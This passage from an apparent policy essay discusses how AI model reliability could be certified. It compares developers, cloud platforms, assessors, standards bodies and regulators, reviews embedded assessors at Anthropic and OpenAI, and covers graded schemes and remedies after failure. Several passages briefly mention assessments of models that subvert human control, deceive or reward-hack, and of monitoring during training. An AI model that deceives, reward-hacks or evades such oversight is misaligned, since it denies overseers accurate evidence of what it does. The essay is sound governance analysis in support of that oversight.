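| Developer | Can test before release and see the model's reasoning | Earns more if the model passes |
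| Cloud platform | Can test the copy it serves and compare several developers' models | Also earns money from selling the model |
| Customer | Knows the job and the cost of mistakes | Usually gets the model only after release; its results may not suit anyone else |
| Independent assessor | Doesn't sell the model | Needs the developer's cooperation before release |
| Standards body | Can set the same test for everyone | Slow, and large companies may shape the rules |
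| Regulator | Can demand access and punish false claims | Slow; current AI safety laws focus on severe risks |

The most practical approach would be to split the work of certification, as companies and auditors do with financial accounts. A standards body would define the test, the developer would run it on every version, and an independent assessor would check a sample of the results. A cloud platform would repeat the test on its own servers, since the same weights can behave differently there.

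No single assessor could test every release itself. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, about one every three months. Google alone released more than eight text models in the Gemini API in the 11 months to October 2026.

But an assessor doesn't have to repeat every test. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI estimated how dangerous someone could make the model by retraining it. Outside assessors reviewed OpenAI's methods and results instead of repeating the expensive experiments, and OpenAI changed its process in response. For a reliability certificate, an assessor could review the questions and the grading, then rerun a random sample of the tests.

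Once a model is released, an assessor may not need the developer's help. METR evaluated several models by the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen) without the companies' involvement. Anyone who can buy access to a model can count how often it invents a citation. An assessor needs special access mainly to test a model before release or to study risks inside the company.

The certifiers would also need a common method. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Solaiman also pointed out that a better software harness could let a weaker model beat a stronger one. A standard test would therefore have to specify the harness as well as the questions.

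Payment is harder to arrange. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture for this work, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the result. That rule removes the most direct incentive to report a favorable result, but an assessor who hopes for another contract may still be lenient. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free access to their models.

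### METR inside Anthropic

The nearest thing to an independent certifier today is the embedded assessor, an outsider who works inside an AI company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes, six METR staff have Anthropic equipment and workspace, and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

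Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to resident bank examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees.

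Gyges is right about authority, since a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The concern about independence is reasonable too, but METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Deeper access has not brought more published evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors saw far more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the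 grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

METR writes that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from that report, which sounds broader than the predefined categories. Certificates of ordinary reliability should be easier to publish in full, because a competitor wouldn't learn how to build a better model from knowing how often this one misreads invoices.

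### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. The table compares their arrangements with METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Severe risks, such as AI speeding up AI research | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions |
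| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control | Six people for four months; selected models, records and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI, using Goodfire's own platform | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
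| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring | Saved versions and records from that run | Public, but OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | Released models only; OpenAI may request redactions |

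The access is narrower than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that only two assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, says Transluce's access is not "employee-like".

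The assessors can at least publish what they were unable to check. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its conditions an essential part of the agreement. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. A certificate should include a list like this, because "we found no problem" means less if the company refused to let the assessor look.

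These terms are better than OpenAI's earlier ones. In November 2025, OpenAI reviewed and approved what assessors wrote before they published it, and its sample contract treated anything they learned from an unreleased model as confidential. An assessor who found a serious fault before launch would have needed written permission to warn customers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Mowshowitz regards Goodfire's role as close to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned this down, but few people would accept an auditor that the audited company had recently tried to buy.

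None of these arrangements certifies ordinary reliability or honesty. Transluce comes closest because it may find out whether OpenAI's tests can detect deception. A low deception rate means little if the test is poor. But Transluce won't set a limit on false answers or tell a hospital how often a model makes things up. Accenture's planned work at Anthropic also focuses on safety, although its knowledge of how businesses use AI would be useful for a reliability test.

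### Graded schemes

A certifier can award grades instead of a single pass. MLCommons, an industry consortium, does this with AILuminate, a test of whether chatbots give harmful responses in 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. In the first full version, from December 2024, a chatbot was "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its responses broke the rules. The other grades depended on how it compared with reference models. If the reference models' rate were 2%, a chatbot would be "Very Good" below 1%, "Good" from 1% to 3%, "Fair" from 3% to 6% and "Poor" above that.

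Grades give customers more information than a pass, and MLCommons keeps AILuminate's official questions hidden to discourage training to the test. But a comparative grade changes meaning when the reference models change. AILuminate also doesn't measure ordinary accuracy, so a tutoring chatbot could get the top grade and still explain photosynthesis incorrectly.

Assurance levels rate how thorough an audit is, not how well the model does in it. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit, proposed four levels for audits of AI companies' safety and security. They range from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A model could do badly in a very thorough audit, so customers would need to know both the result and the level.

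A reliability certificate could work the same way. The lowest level might mean that the developer ran the test itself, the next that an assessor had rerun a sample of it, and the highest that an assessor had run the whole test with questions the developer had never seen. A small company could start at the lowest level without claiming that its model had been checked more thoroughly than it had.

### What should follow a failure

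A model that fails before release doesn't get the label for that use. If it fails afterwards, the provider has more to do because customers may already depend on it.

The provider should withdraw the label once a retest shows a clear failure rather than a result that chance could explain. It can sometimes keep the model available, because some customers will have tested their own uses and found nothing wrong. It should tell all customers which use failed, in which version and since when. After the routing fault in Claude Sonnet 4, for example, an insurer that had used the model to sort claims would have needed the fault's start and end dates to know which claims to recheck.

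A rollback helps if a recent change to the served system caused the failure, but not if the model never met the standard it was certified to meet.

Compensation is the most difficult remedy. Cloud providers commonly give customers credits when a service is down longer than the contract allows, and they could do the same when a model falls below its certified level. But provider and customer would first have to agree on how to count the wrong answers, probably through a third-party retest. Large payments could also encourage developers to set low thresholds or certify nothing. It would be more sensible to start with refunds for cases where the provider knew about a failure and kept the label anyway.

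An outside certifier must also be able to announce a failure without the developer's permission. Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI decides on requests for more access, and disputes go to its executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This may be enough for a six-week pilot, but a contract for certification should guarantee the assessor's access until the certificate expires, so that the developer can't cut it off after a bad result.
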